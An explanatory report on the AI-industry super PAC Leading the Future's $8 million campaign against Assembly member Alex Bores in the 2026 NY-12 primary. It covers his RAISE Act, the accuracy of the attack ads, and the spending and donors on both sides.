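# Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in New York's 12th congressional district

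## Why did Leading the Future choose Alex Bores as its first target?

Alex Bores is a member of the New York State Assembly who ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district (NY-12), in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political network with money from AI investors and executives, announced that he would be its first target. It spent about $8 million against him, while groups on the other side of the AI debate, some with ties to the AI developer Anthropic, spent about $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

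Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend without limit for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). It spends through independent expenditures, which are advertisements and other messages that urge a vote for or against someone without any campaign's involvement. It must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the figures. The policy dispute behind the race is about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. The two sides disagree over whether Congress should replace the states' AI rules with one national standard, and whether the states should hold off until it does.

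### The candidate and the open seat

Bores grew up in Manhattan and worked in technology for nearly a decade, first at the data company Palantir and then at startups, and earned a master's degree in computer science during that time. He won his Assembly seat in 2022 and took office in 2023. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, a March 2026 Politico Magazine article reposted by INR Forum, quotes part of his 2022 pitch, that "one person in Albany should know how tech works".

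Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would not run again, and Bores entered the race in October. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. More than half a dozen others also sought it, and *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes the main ones. Lasher, a former aide to Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, had both men's endorsements. Jack Schlossberg, an influencer and activist, is President Kennedy's grandson. George Conway is a former Republican lawyer who became one of Donald Trump's sharpest critics.

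### The RAISE Act in its two versions

Bores told Tech Brew that he wrote the first draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in August 2024 and sent it to "all of the major developers" for comment, then did the same with a second draft that December. CNBC repeated this account in an explainer that is preserved as Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*. The early bill was tougher than the one that passed. When Bores discussed it on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *The RAISE Act*, he stressed third-party audits of developers and protection for whistleblowers, neither of which is in the final text. Politico Magazine reports that the audits, among the provisions the industry disliked most, were removed over many rounds of revision. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored the bill in the State Senate, which passed it on June 12, 2025 (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes'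 AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*).

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to very few companies. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a smaller model derived from such a model at a cost above $5 million. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such training. Before releasing a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, put safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

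These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Bores told CNBC that opponents had pushed back fiercely against this clause. He defended it by citing tobacco companies, which kept selling cigarettes despite knowing they caused cancer.

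Lobbying against the bill intensified after it passed. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Bores claimed that staff of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress to turn them against it. Criticism also came from outside the firms that later paid for the campaign against him. Anthropic's Jack Clark called some definitions overbroad or unclear and saw a risk to smaller companies. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported, based on disclosure and advertising records, that by October the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000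 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills.

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. Hochul used this power to propose replacing the whole text with something close to SB 53, the milder law California had adopted that autumn. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate, then a compromise based on California's wording with a few additions from the sponsors. She signed on December 19, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The agreed changes are in a separate bill, the New York State Senate's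 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeals the June article and replaces it.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in total training costs for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Ban where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
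| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
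| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' main success, since Hochul had first offered 15 days. But it now covers fewer events, and a developer whose model is stolen has to report the theft only if someone is hurt. The revenue test matters for companies that train very large models before they have much to sell. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's startup, as an example. Such companies must still report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

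The new text goes further than the old in some places. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Bores treated the result as a win, telling Route Fifty that it proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Leading the Future and its case for one national standard

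Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The Brockmans had given $12.5 million each by April 2026, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). That month, the network said its fundraising totaled more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

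Two strategists from opposite parties run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto is also the spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and opposed candidates sceptical of crypto. Citation Needed lists several arms of the network: Think Big, a super PAC for Democratic races, which paid for the advertisements against Bores; American Mission, a second super PAC; and Build American AI, a nonprofit. Build American AI runs issue advertising to promote the industry's legislative agenda, chiefly federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

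From the start, Leading the Future's leaders framed their case around preemption. At the launch, they told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", in a statement that Fortune (2025) reprinted. Fortune added that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress had dropped earlier that year. The network said it would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

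Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the Chamber of Progress, gave Rogelberg another account of Leading the Future's origins. He said its founders were reacting to Anthropic's support for state AI legislation, and that without it "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". This may well explain why the network exists, but it explains the choice of Bores less well, given Clark's doubts about Bores's bill.

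### The announcement and the size of the pledge

Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores as the group's first target on Monday, November 17, 2025. Politico reported this first, and CNBC published their statement, which Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* reposts. They accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country, and cited the RAISE Act as an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. They said America needed "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework". Bores replied that the network feared regulators who understood its business, and he began fundraising off the attack the same day.

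CNBC reported only that the planned campaign would cost "millions of dollars". Some reposts called it a "multibillion-dollar" effort, which is impossible for a network that started with about $100 million. In Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Bores describes a $100 million ad campaign against him, but that figure matches the network's entire launch fund, not the budget for one primary.

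The figure of $10 million also comes from Bores. In an essay for The Nation a week before the vote, Bores (2026), in *Alex Bores*, wrote that the group first promised "millions" and three weeks later "at least $10 million". That would put the larger promise in early December, around the time of the first advertisement. The group itself gave a lower figure at the time, telling CNN, in a story that KION carried, that its first advertisements in New York and Texas were the "opening phase" of a seven-figure campaign. The final $8 million was less than the pledge Bores reported.

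### A patchwork of laws, or a warning to other politicians?

The network's backers almost certainly disliked the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was supporting a campaign against it months before Bores ran for Congress, and the network has complained about a patchwork of state laws since its first public statement.

Vlasto's later remarks complicate this. In July 2026, two weeks after the primary, he denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act, which he had attacked in November. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) attributes the change to Hochul's amendments, which is a fair explanation as far as the law itself is concerned. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, and left a law that would be mostly familiar to a company already complying with California's. Because the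 two states' rules were now nearly the same, they were a poor example of a patchwork. The group's acceptance of these rules suggests that it had objected mainly to what the June bill required, and less to a state imposing the requirements.

The amendments do not explain why the campaign against Bores continued. By December 19, the provisions the network objected to were already due to be removed from the June text. Yet the network had spent only about $1.3 million by mid-February, and more than four fifths of its eventual total came later. Lasher had co-sponsored the same act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out, but the network did not target him.

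The network may have chosen Bores because it was looking ahead to Congress, where any national standard will be written. Bores had wanted a stronger law than the one he got, and he argued in The Nation that the industry meant to keep him from taking the same plan to Washington. He told CNBC that there should eventually be a national standard, but that states should not have to stop legislating before Congress has solved the problem, a position the network opposes. Still, $8 million is a lot to spend to keep one new member out of a 435-member House.

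The sum makes more sense if it was meant to influence other politicians. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group with some funding from AI sceptics, told Politico Magazine that the real goal was "to scare other legislators into submission". Bores agrees, and wrote that the network's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him, though the November statement that CNBC printed doesn't contain that phrase. Both men have a stake in this explanation. Kovacevich has much less of one, since his trade group had asked Hochul to veto the bill, but he gave Rogelberg a similar explanation. He said such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians", in this case that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. That description doesn't fit Bores well, since he had sent his drafts to the developers. He says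 California venture capital groups were the ones who declined to mark them up.

Vlasto gave Politico Magazine a similar explanation. He said the first advertisement was meant to frame Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem, his label for people who fear catastrophe from AI. He also said the network had released it alongside a spot for a friendly candidate in Texas to show the contrast. Legislators and donors who follow AI policy would notice that contrast, though it is of little use to a Manhattan voter.

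NY-12 was a good place to send a warning because the district is full of journalists and there was no incumbent to beat. The odds were also favourable, as a person familiar with AI political spending told the magazine anonymously: "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." The bill is enough to explain why the network targeted Bores, but its decisions to target him first and to keep spending after Hochul had rewritten the bill are easier to explain as a warning to others.

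## What did the advertisements say, and how did Bores answer them?

Think Big's harshest advertisement against Bores concerned his former job at Palantir, which supplies software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The ad came out in January 2026, six weeks after an opening ad about the RAISE Act.

Bores had expected the group to avoid AI and pick a more prominent issue, as tech-backed groups had done in earlier races. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told Politico Magazine before any ad had appeared, in an article reposted by INR Forum, "because they're in the wrong." He was relying on polls. Gold, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites one from Gallup in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

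### The ads in order of release

In a 42-second video ad in December, a narrator said that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. Think Big laid his face over the state capitol and used the slogan "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress", which Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025) quotes. The narrator also predicted that the bill would crush innovation and lead to job losses in New York, which is hard to believe because it applied to so few companies. The line about Albany was closer to the truth, since the final law set up a state oversight office.

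The same ad tied Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. The link was effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how charity can do the most good. Some of its members see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Think Big showed a newspaper story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and effective altruists had attended, then cut to an image of Bankman-Fried, once a major funder of the movement, as a prisoner. Vlasto told Politico Magazine he thought he had put Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit.

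Think Big released the Palantir ad on television and online on Friday, January 23, 2026. The 30-second ad was entirely about Palantir and ICE and did not mention AI policy. The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) replayed the audio, in which the narrator said that Bores "made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* reports that Bores's LinkedIn page appeared on screen and that the narrator concluded, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that". The New York Times' *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026) describes anxious electronic music over pictures of paramilitaries in the street. Federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis that month, and ICE was leading the news.

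In early February, Leading the Future posted another spot on social media, pointing out that Palantir employees were donating to Bores's campaign. The donations were small. Bores had already said publicly that the employees gave $15,200 on his first day of fundraising in October, a little over 1% of the $1.2 million he raised that day, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026).

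Think Big raised Bankman-Fried again in a March mailer, which Grigera Naón (2026) reported on March 20. The group told voters that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from the FTX founder, and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", according to MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*. State election filings confirm the figure, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. But the support was indirect and came in 2022, when Bores first ran for the Assembly, according to Kim's *Pro-technology PAC attacks candidate over alleged receipt of Sam Bankman-Fried funds*.

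There is much less evidence for the claim that Bankman-Fried's "buddies" were still paying for Bores's campaign. Donors affiliated with AI safety groups gave Bores around $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and many of those groups grew out of effective altruism. That connects some of his donors to a movement Bankman-Fried once funded, but it doesn't make them Bankman-Fried's friends. Bankman-Fried was also an odd target for this network, since Vlasto speaks for both the network and the crypto industry's super PAC.

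The last wave of advertisements came in the final month. Citation Needed lists Think Big's purchases of television, digital and direct-mail advertising against Bores between May 28 and June 2, using filings that give the medium and cost but not the message. The Associated Press described one television ad, which ran during a debate on June 4 and claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores (ABC News, *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district*, 2026). Groups that had received money from Anthropic were spending heavily for him by then. But it is unlikely that the company bought his position on AI, because the RAISE Act had passed months before Anthropic put money into the midterms. Anthropic's Jack Clark had also criticised the act.

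Of the ads that reporters described in detail, only the December one made an argument about AI policy. Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing it and an initial $326,000 on the Palantir ad. Bores had predicted most of the campaign correctly, except for how it opened.

### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019. By then he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He told The Ezra Klein Show that he handled the civilian agencies. His teams worked with the Justice Department, helped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention track epidemics, and helped the Department of Veterans Affairs staff its hospitals. He has always said that he never worked on the ICE contract, which began before he joined the company.

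Bores's best evidence against the ad is his account of dealing with the Justice Department in early 2017. The department's contract limited the work to three types of case, which both sides had to agree on. When the first Trump administration took over, Bores met the department's new leaders and asked what they wanted. They named the opioid epidemic and violent crime, and he accepted both. They then asked for civil immigration, and he says he refused: "We're not touching that." His campaign gave City & State a shorter version of this account in January.

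Palantir's contract with ICE had no such limit. The company had signed it with Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE that pursued drug and human trafficking. Early in Trump's first term, Palantir said it would not work with the division that handles deportations, but in 2017 the Intercept reported that this division was also using the system. Bores says he and other employees asked the company to ban that use in the contract, and that executives made clear they would renew it without a ban.

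In 2022 Bores said that he quit "when they made the decision to renew without putting in safeguards". ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said that he had expected the renewal, and that he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement. When he left, he already had a job lined up at Merlon.ai, a startup that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks.

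Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported that Bores faced a complaint about sexual comments shortly before he left Palantir. According to Klein's summary of the story, it also reported that he cited burnout and travel in his exit interview. Bores denies that he was disciplined or that he left because of the complaint. He says it arose from his retelling of a client's presentation and went no further than one conversation. He also says that he had raised the ICE work internally and had been looking for another job for months.

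### How much of the Palantir ad was true?

Think Big was right that Bores held a senior job at Palantir while the company worked for ICE, and that Palantir's software reached the agency's deportation officers. He was presumably paid well, although the "hundreds of thousands" doesn't come from any figure he has published.

The ad wrongly presented Bores as the person who built and sold the ICE system. No public evidence shows that he worked on that contract. The closest thing to a link is a 2018 patent for a database system with his name on it. His campaign told City & State, for its article *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, that Palantir used the software to read big banks' loan records for the Justice Department and never used it for ICE. The ad also left out that Bores had refused immigration work and had left Palantir seven years earlier.

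Much of this defence rests on what Bores and his staff say, and an outsider cannot easily check who worked on what inside Palantir. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* gives it some support. The two current and three former Palantir employees interviewed all called the campaign opportunistic, and some thought the ads misrepresented his record.

Leading the Future could fairly have asked why Bores stayed at Palantir so long. That attack would have been more accurate, and in Manhattan it might have hurt him nearly as much. Concerns about the company's ICE contract had been public for about two years when he left, and the only internal objections he could cite to City & State were conversations with colleagues. The president of Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, had criticised his Palantir career before the ad came out.

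Vlasto defended the ad by accusing Bores of posturing, saying that "his own record shows years spent working inside the very systems he attacks". He also called on Bores to disclose what he had worked on at Palantir, whether ICE had used any of it, and how much he had earned, all of which the ad's narrator had already stated as fact. Vlasto was franker with Politico Magazine, saying that Palantir was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whatever campaign was most effective.

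### A Palantir co-founder's money

Bores's supporters accused the sponsors of hypocrisy, because Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's founding backers, co-founded Palantir, where Bores once worked. Lonsdale was financing the network behind an ad that said Bores "should never, ever be in Congress", a line quoted in Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*. The February ad is an even clearer case, since it criticized Bores for taking money from Palantir's staff.

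Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and not to Think Big. That may well be correct. City & State called it "a technical distinction". The two super PACs keep separate accounts but belong to one network under the same leaders, and Lonsdale had backed that network from the start.

The reporting names Lonsdale, one of several Palantir co-founders, as the donor, rather than the company itself. The hypocrisy charge doesn't settle whether the ad was accurate, but it does suggest that the network's backers had no particular objection to Palantir's work for ICE. The employees who spoke to Fast Company drew much the same conclusion, and several of them thought the ads had more to do with politics inside the tech industry than with immigration enforcement.

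### Letters, interviews and an essay

Bores treated the attacks as publicity from the day of the announcement in November. He told a workshop on AI and journalism in Washington how he responded when the group threatened to spend millions against him for wanting to regulate AI: "I just basically forward that to my constituents." When the December ad came out, he filmed a reply while walking down a city street and said, "AI billionaires, go have fun."

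Bores's campaign responded more seriously to the Palantir ad. Over the weekend after its release, the campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations carrying the ad. It alleged "false and defamatory statements" and complained that Think Big had bought the time too late on Friday for stations to pull the ad before Monday. Campaign consultants told City & State that such letters are fairly common, though candidates don't send them over every negative ad. Think Big refused to back down, and City & State could not establish whether any station planned to drop the ad. In April, Klein was still telling district residents that they might have seen "these endless attacks".

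Bores also gave long interviews and tried to shift the subject from Palantir to the people paying for the ads. He told NOTUS, in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, that $100 million was "an insane amount" for anyone to spend, but that for these donors it was like a venture capital investment, "because their returns could be trillions". He overstated the other side's position when he described it as saying that no one should regulate AI at all. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Its spokesperson told The New Republic, in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

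In his essay for The Nation on June 16, Bores argued that if the ads beat him, legislators across the country would avoid AI, and that if he won, other politicians would see that they could survive the spending. He claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. He called Leading the Future's money "in its way, a credential" and compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who told a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich.

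The essay is an incomplete answer to the ads. Bores named Lonsdale as a Palantir co-founder but described his own career only as "nearly a decade in the tech industry". He warned of "tens of millions of dollars in attack ads" when the group had spent under $8 million. He also wrote that "the only answer to organized money is organized people", but did not mention the groups that were by then spending more than $10 million to help him.

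### The June debate

His rivals had already raised that point in a June 4 debate on the local channel PIX11. Moments after it began, Lasher said that Bores "only wants to tell you half the story". The other half, he said, was that Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect Bores and a crypto billionaire was spending $3.5 million. The billionaire was Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic. Lasher was right that AI money was backing both sides, but he wrongly blamed the attacks on "one AI company", when a network of investors and executives was paying for them.

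Jack Schlossberg instead called Bores's plans for AI rules "a dream come true" for tech companies and said they would leave those firms with too much power, according to ABC News. This criticism was hard to reconcile with the industry's long campaign against the RAISE Act, though the final law leaves developers to write their own safety plans and assess their own risks.

Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" and added that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party". This was a weak answer to Lasher, whose main point was true. Bores could have said that he had no control over outside groups' spending, or that his bill predated it.

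The channel then cut him off for a commercial break in which three of the five ads were about him. Think Big's "bought and sold" ad ran first, followed by two from his supporters. One of those two was voiced by a robot that introduced itself as the AI super PAC built to destroy him. When the debate resumed, Bores told viewers he was nothing like the man in the texts, mailers and television ads, but was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well".

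## How much was spent for and against Bores, and by whom?

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. Groups that favoured AI regulation spent roughly $18 million to $20 million supporting him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher. The pro-Bores total is a range because two counts of one super PAC's spending conflict.

Most of these figures come from reports to the FEC. Groups that buy ads for or against a candidate must report the spending within a day or two, along with a running total for the year. Super PACs also file periodic reports that list their donors and their other costs, such as polling.

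### How the spending grew

Think Big raised $5.5 million in 2025 but spent only $118,350 on independent expenditures, according to the FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026). The $118,350 paid for the December ad about the RAISE Act. By mid-February Think Big had spent another $1.2 million, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC aligned with the nonprofit Public First Action, then entered the race with $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

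The table shows each group's cumulative spending. The June 4 figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the June 10 figures come from filings by Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC.

| Date | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $118,350 | None |
| Mid-February 2026 | $1.34 million | $450,000 |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $3.01 million |
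| June 10 | $6.59 million | $3.94 million |
| Final | $8.16 million | $13.1 million or $15.0 million |

Until early June the two sides' spending was fairly close. Bores's supporters, including two smaller super PACs, had spent $5.50 million by June 4, about a third more than Think Big. After June 10 Think Big added about $1.6 million, while Jobs and Democracy PAC added at least $9 million. Citation Needed lists that PAC's late purchases, mostly digital and television ads but also newspaper ads, digital billboards and $3,330 for a truck carrying a billboard. Think Big's last listed purchase against Bores was a $70,738 mailing on June 15, eight days before the vote.

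A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic that candidates who champion AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". That was a reasonable description in February, when Think Big was the only group spending on the race, but by the end of the race Bores's supporters were outspending Think Big by more than two to one.

Think Big's reported total was $1.8 million short of the "at least $10 million" that Bores said the network had promised. The network may have come closer to $10 million, because super PACs don't have to assign polling, research and consulting costs to a particular race. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that by mid-October the group's total spending exceeded its combined independent expenditures by over $4 million. Some of that difference may have gone toward the campaign against Bores, but the filings don't show how much.

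Bores was the only candidate Think Big opposed, and spending against him made up 43% of its independent expenditures. That was nearly six times the next largest amount it spent on a candidate, which was in support of Jesse Jackson Jr.

### Who paid for the ads against him

Leading the Future collects money from donors and passes it to Think Big and American Mission. By late April it had not reported buying any ads itself. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, listed its donors in a complaint to the FEC. Andreessen Horowitz had given $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each. Nearly all the rest came from the Brockmans, who had given $25 million. Perplexity had given $100,000.

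Leading the Future had sent $10 million to each of the two super PACs by then. It sent each another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By mid-October, it had supplied $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big had raised, and investor Ron Conway had given the other $500,000 directly.

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had provided four fifths of Leading the Future's money by April, and the Brockmans one fifth. Donations are pooled, so nobody can trace a particular donor's money to the spending against Bores. If that spending came from donors in the same proportions, about $6.4 million came from the firm and its founders and $1.6 million from the Brockmans. Rogelberg's headline about a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore leaves out the biggest funder on one side.

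According to the complaint, a company that appears to be Joe Lonsdale's gave $250,000 to American Mission, which also supports Vlasto's defence of Lonsdale's money.

### The Delaware company that Think Big paid

Every independent expenditure that Think Big had reported by the end of April went to one company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Lantern was registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Its address is a rented mailbox in Nevada, and the Campaign Legal Center found no website or other clients for it. American Mission paid nearly all its money to a similar company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, which was registered the same day as Lantern.

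The watchdog alleges that both companies exist to hide the names of the firms that did the work, and that over $10.5 million had gone through them by May 5, when it filed its complaint. Think Big's February and June filings list Lantern as the payee for television and digital ads against Bores. If the group kept to that practice, nearly all of the $8.16 million went through Lantern.

It is less clear whether the arrangement breaks the law. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee doesn't have to list a vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is a separate business, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Lantern appears to fail the last condition. The evidence on the other two is circumstantial, since public records don't show who runs the company. The complaint also acknowledges that three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar case, arguing that the duty to list subcontractors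 applies only when the vendor is merely a conduit. The Campaign Legal Center considers that view legally wrong and is fighting the dismissal in court.

### OpenAI's connection to the network

The donations in the complaint include money from OpenAI's president but none from OpenAI itself. The company's role in setting up the network is well documented, however. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on the creation of Leading the Future and its affiliates. People in AI policy also believe that he picked Vlasto as one of the network's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked.

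OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about these links at a tense meeting in May. On June 1, three weeks before the primary, OpenAI said that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations" and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had given a different account a month earlier. He told Transformer by text message that four entities funded him and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When asked later how the leadership worked, he wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions.

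Leamer may have been counting Greg Brockman's gift as the company's. Outsiders can't check, because Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said congressional offices also make this connection, routinely saying "OpenAI wants" and then describing what Leading the Future wants.

Some OpenAI employees objected to this. Joshua Achiam, then the company's chief futurist, wrote that he was not aware of any relationship OpenAI had "as a company" with Bores. His statement is consistent with the donor records, but it doesn't address Lehane's part in founding the network.

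OpenAI staff also funded Bores's side, making 21 contributions worth $57,500 to his campaign by June 4. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 each to Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, two super PACs that supported Bores, according to federal records.

### Anthropic's gift and the largest group for Bores

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors either, is the main funder of Jobs and Democracy PAC. By the end of September the super PAC had raised $20.7 million, including $19.5 million from entities named Public First or Public First Action, according to Transformer. Its largest individual donor was Jan Leike of Anthropic, who gave $100,000.

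In July, four weeks after the primary, Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million. Anthropic said the group could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not for elections at any level of government. The February announcement had not mentioned that restriction.

Public First Action could have kept to it and still paid for the ads. The group had raised more than $80 million by June 30, a quarter of that in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Without those late donations and Anthropic's gift, it would still have had about $40 million, far more than Jobs and Democracy PAC spent in Manhattan.

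But a restricted gift can still help an election campaign indirectly. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend other donors' money on ads. So although Anthropic's $20 million did not buy ads for Bores, it made it easier for Public First Action to buy them. Some of Anthropic's leaders also gave separately. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network.

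### The smaller groups for Bores

Dream NYC supported only Bores and spent about $2.48 million. Its early money came from a few wealthy donors. By the end of March, Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic had given $290,000 of its first $402,510, according to Transformer. More than three quarters of its spending came after June 4.

Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple funded a super PAC called You Can Push Back. He had given it $3.51 million by the end of May, the figure Lasher drew on when he spoke of a crypto billionaire in the June debate. But only $1.9 million of that had gone on independent expenditures, according to You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Another $1 million had gone on operating costs, including $350,000 for a field programme. The group bought at least $85,000 more in digital ads for Bores in June. Not all of Larsen's contribution should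 count as money for Bores, because the group had also reported spending $949,259 on a House race in Colorado by June 9.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by progressive groups, spent much less. It first spent $250,000 on two videos about the AI billionaires opposing Bores, according to Wimbish. Citation Needed lists two items on June 18 totaling $285,000, which may be the same purchase with production costs included.

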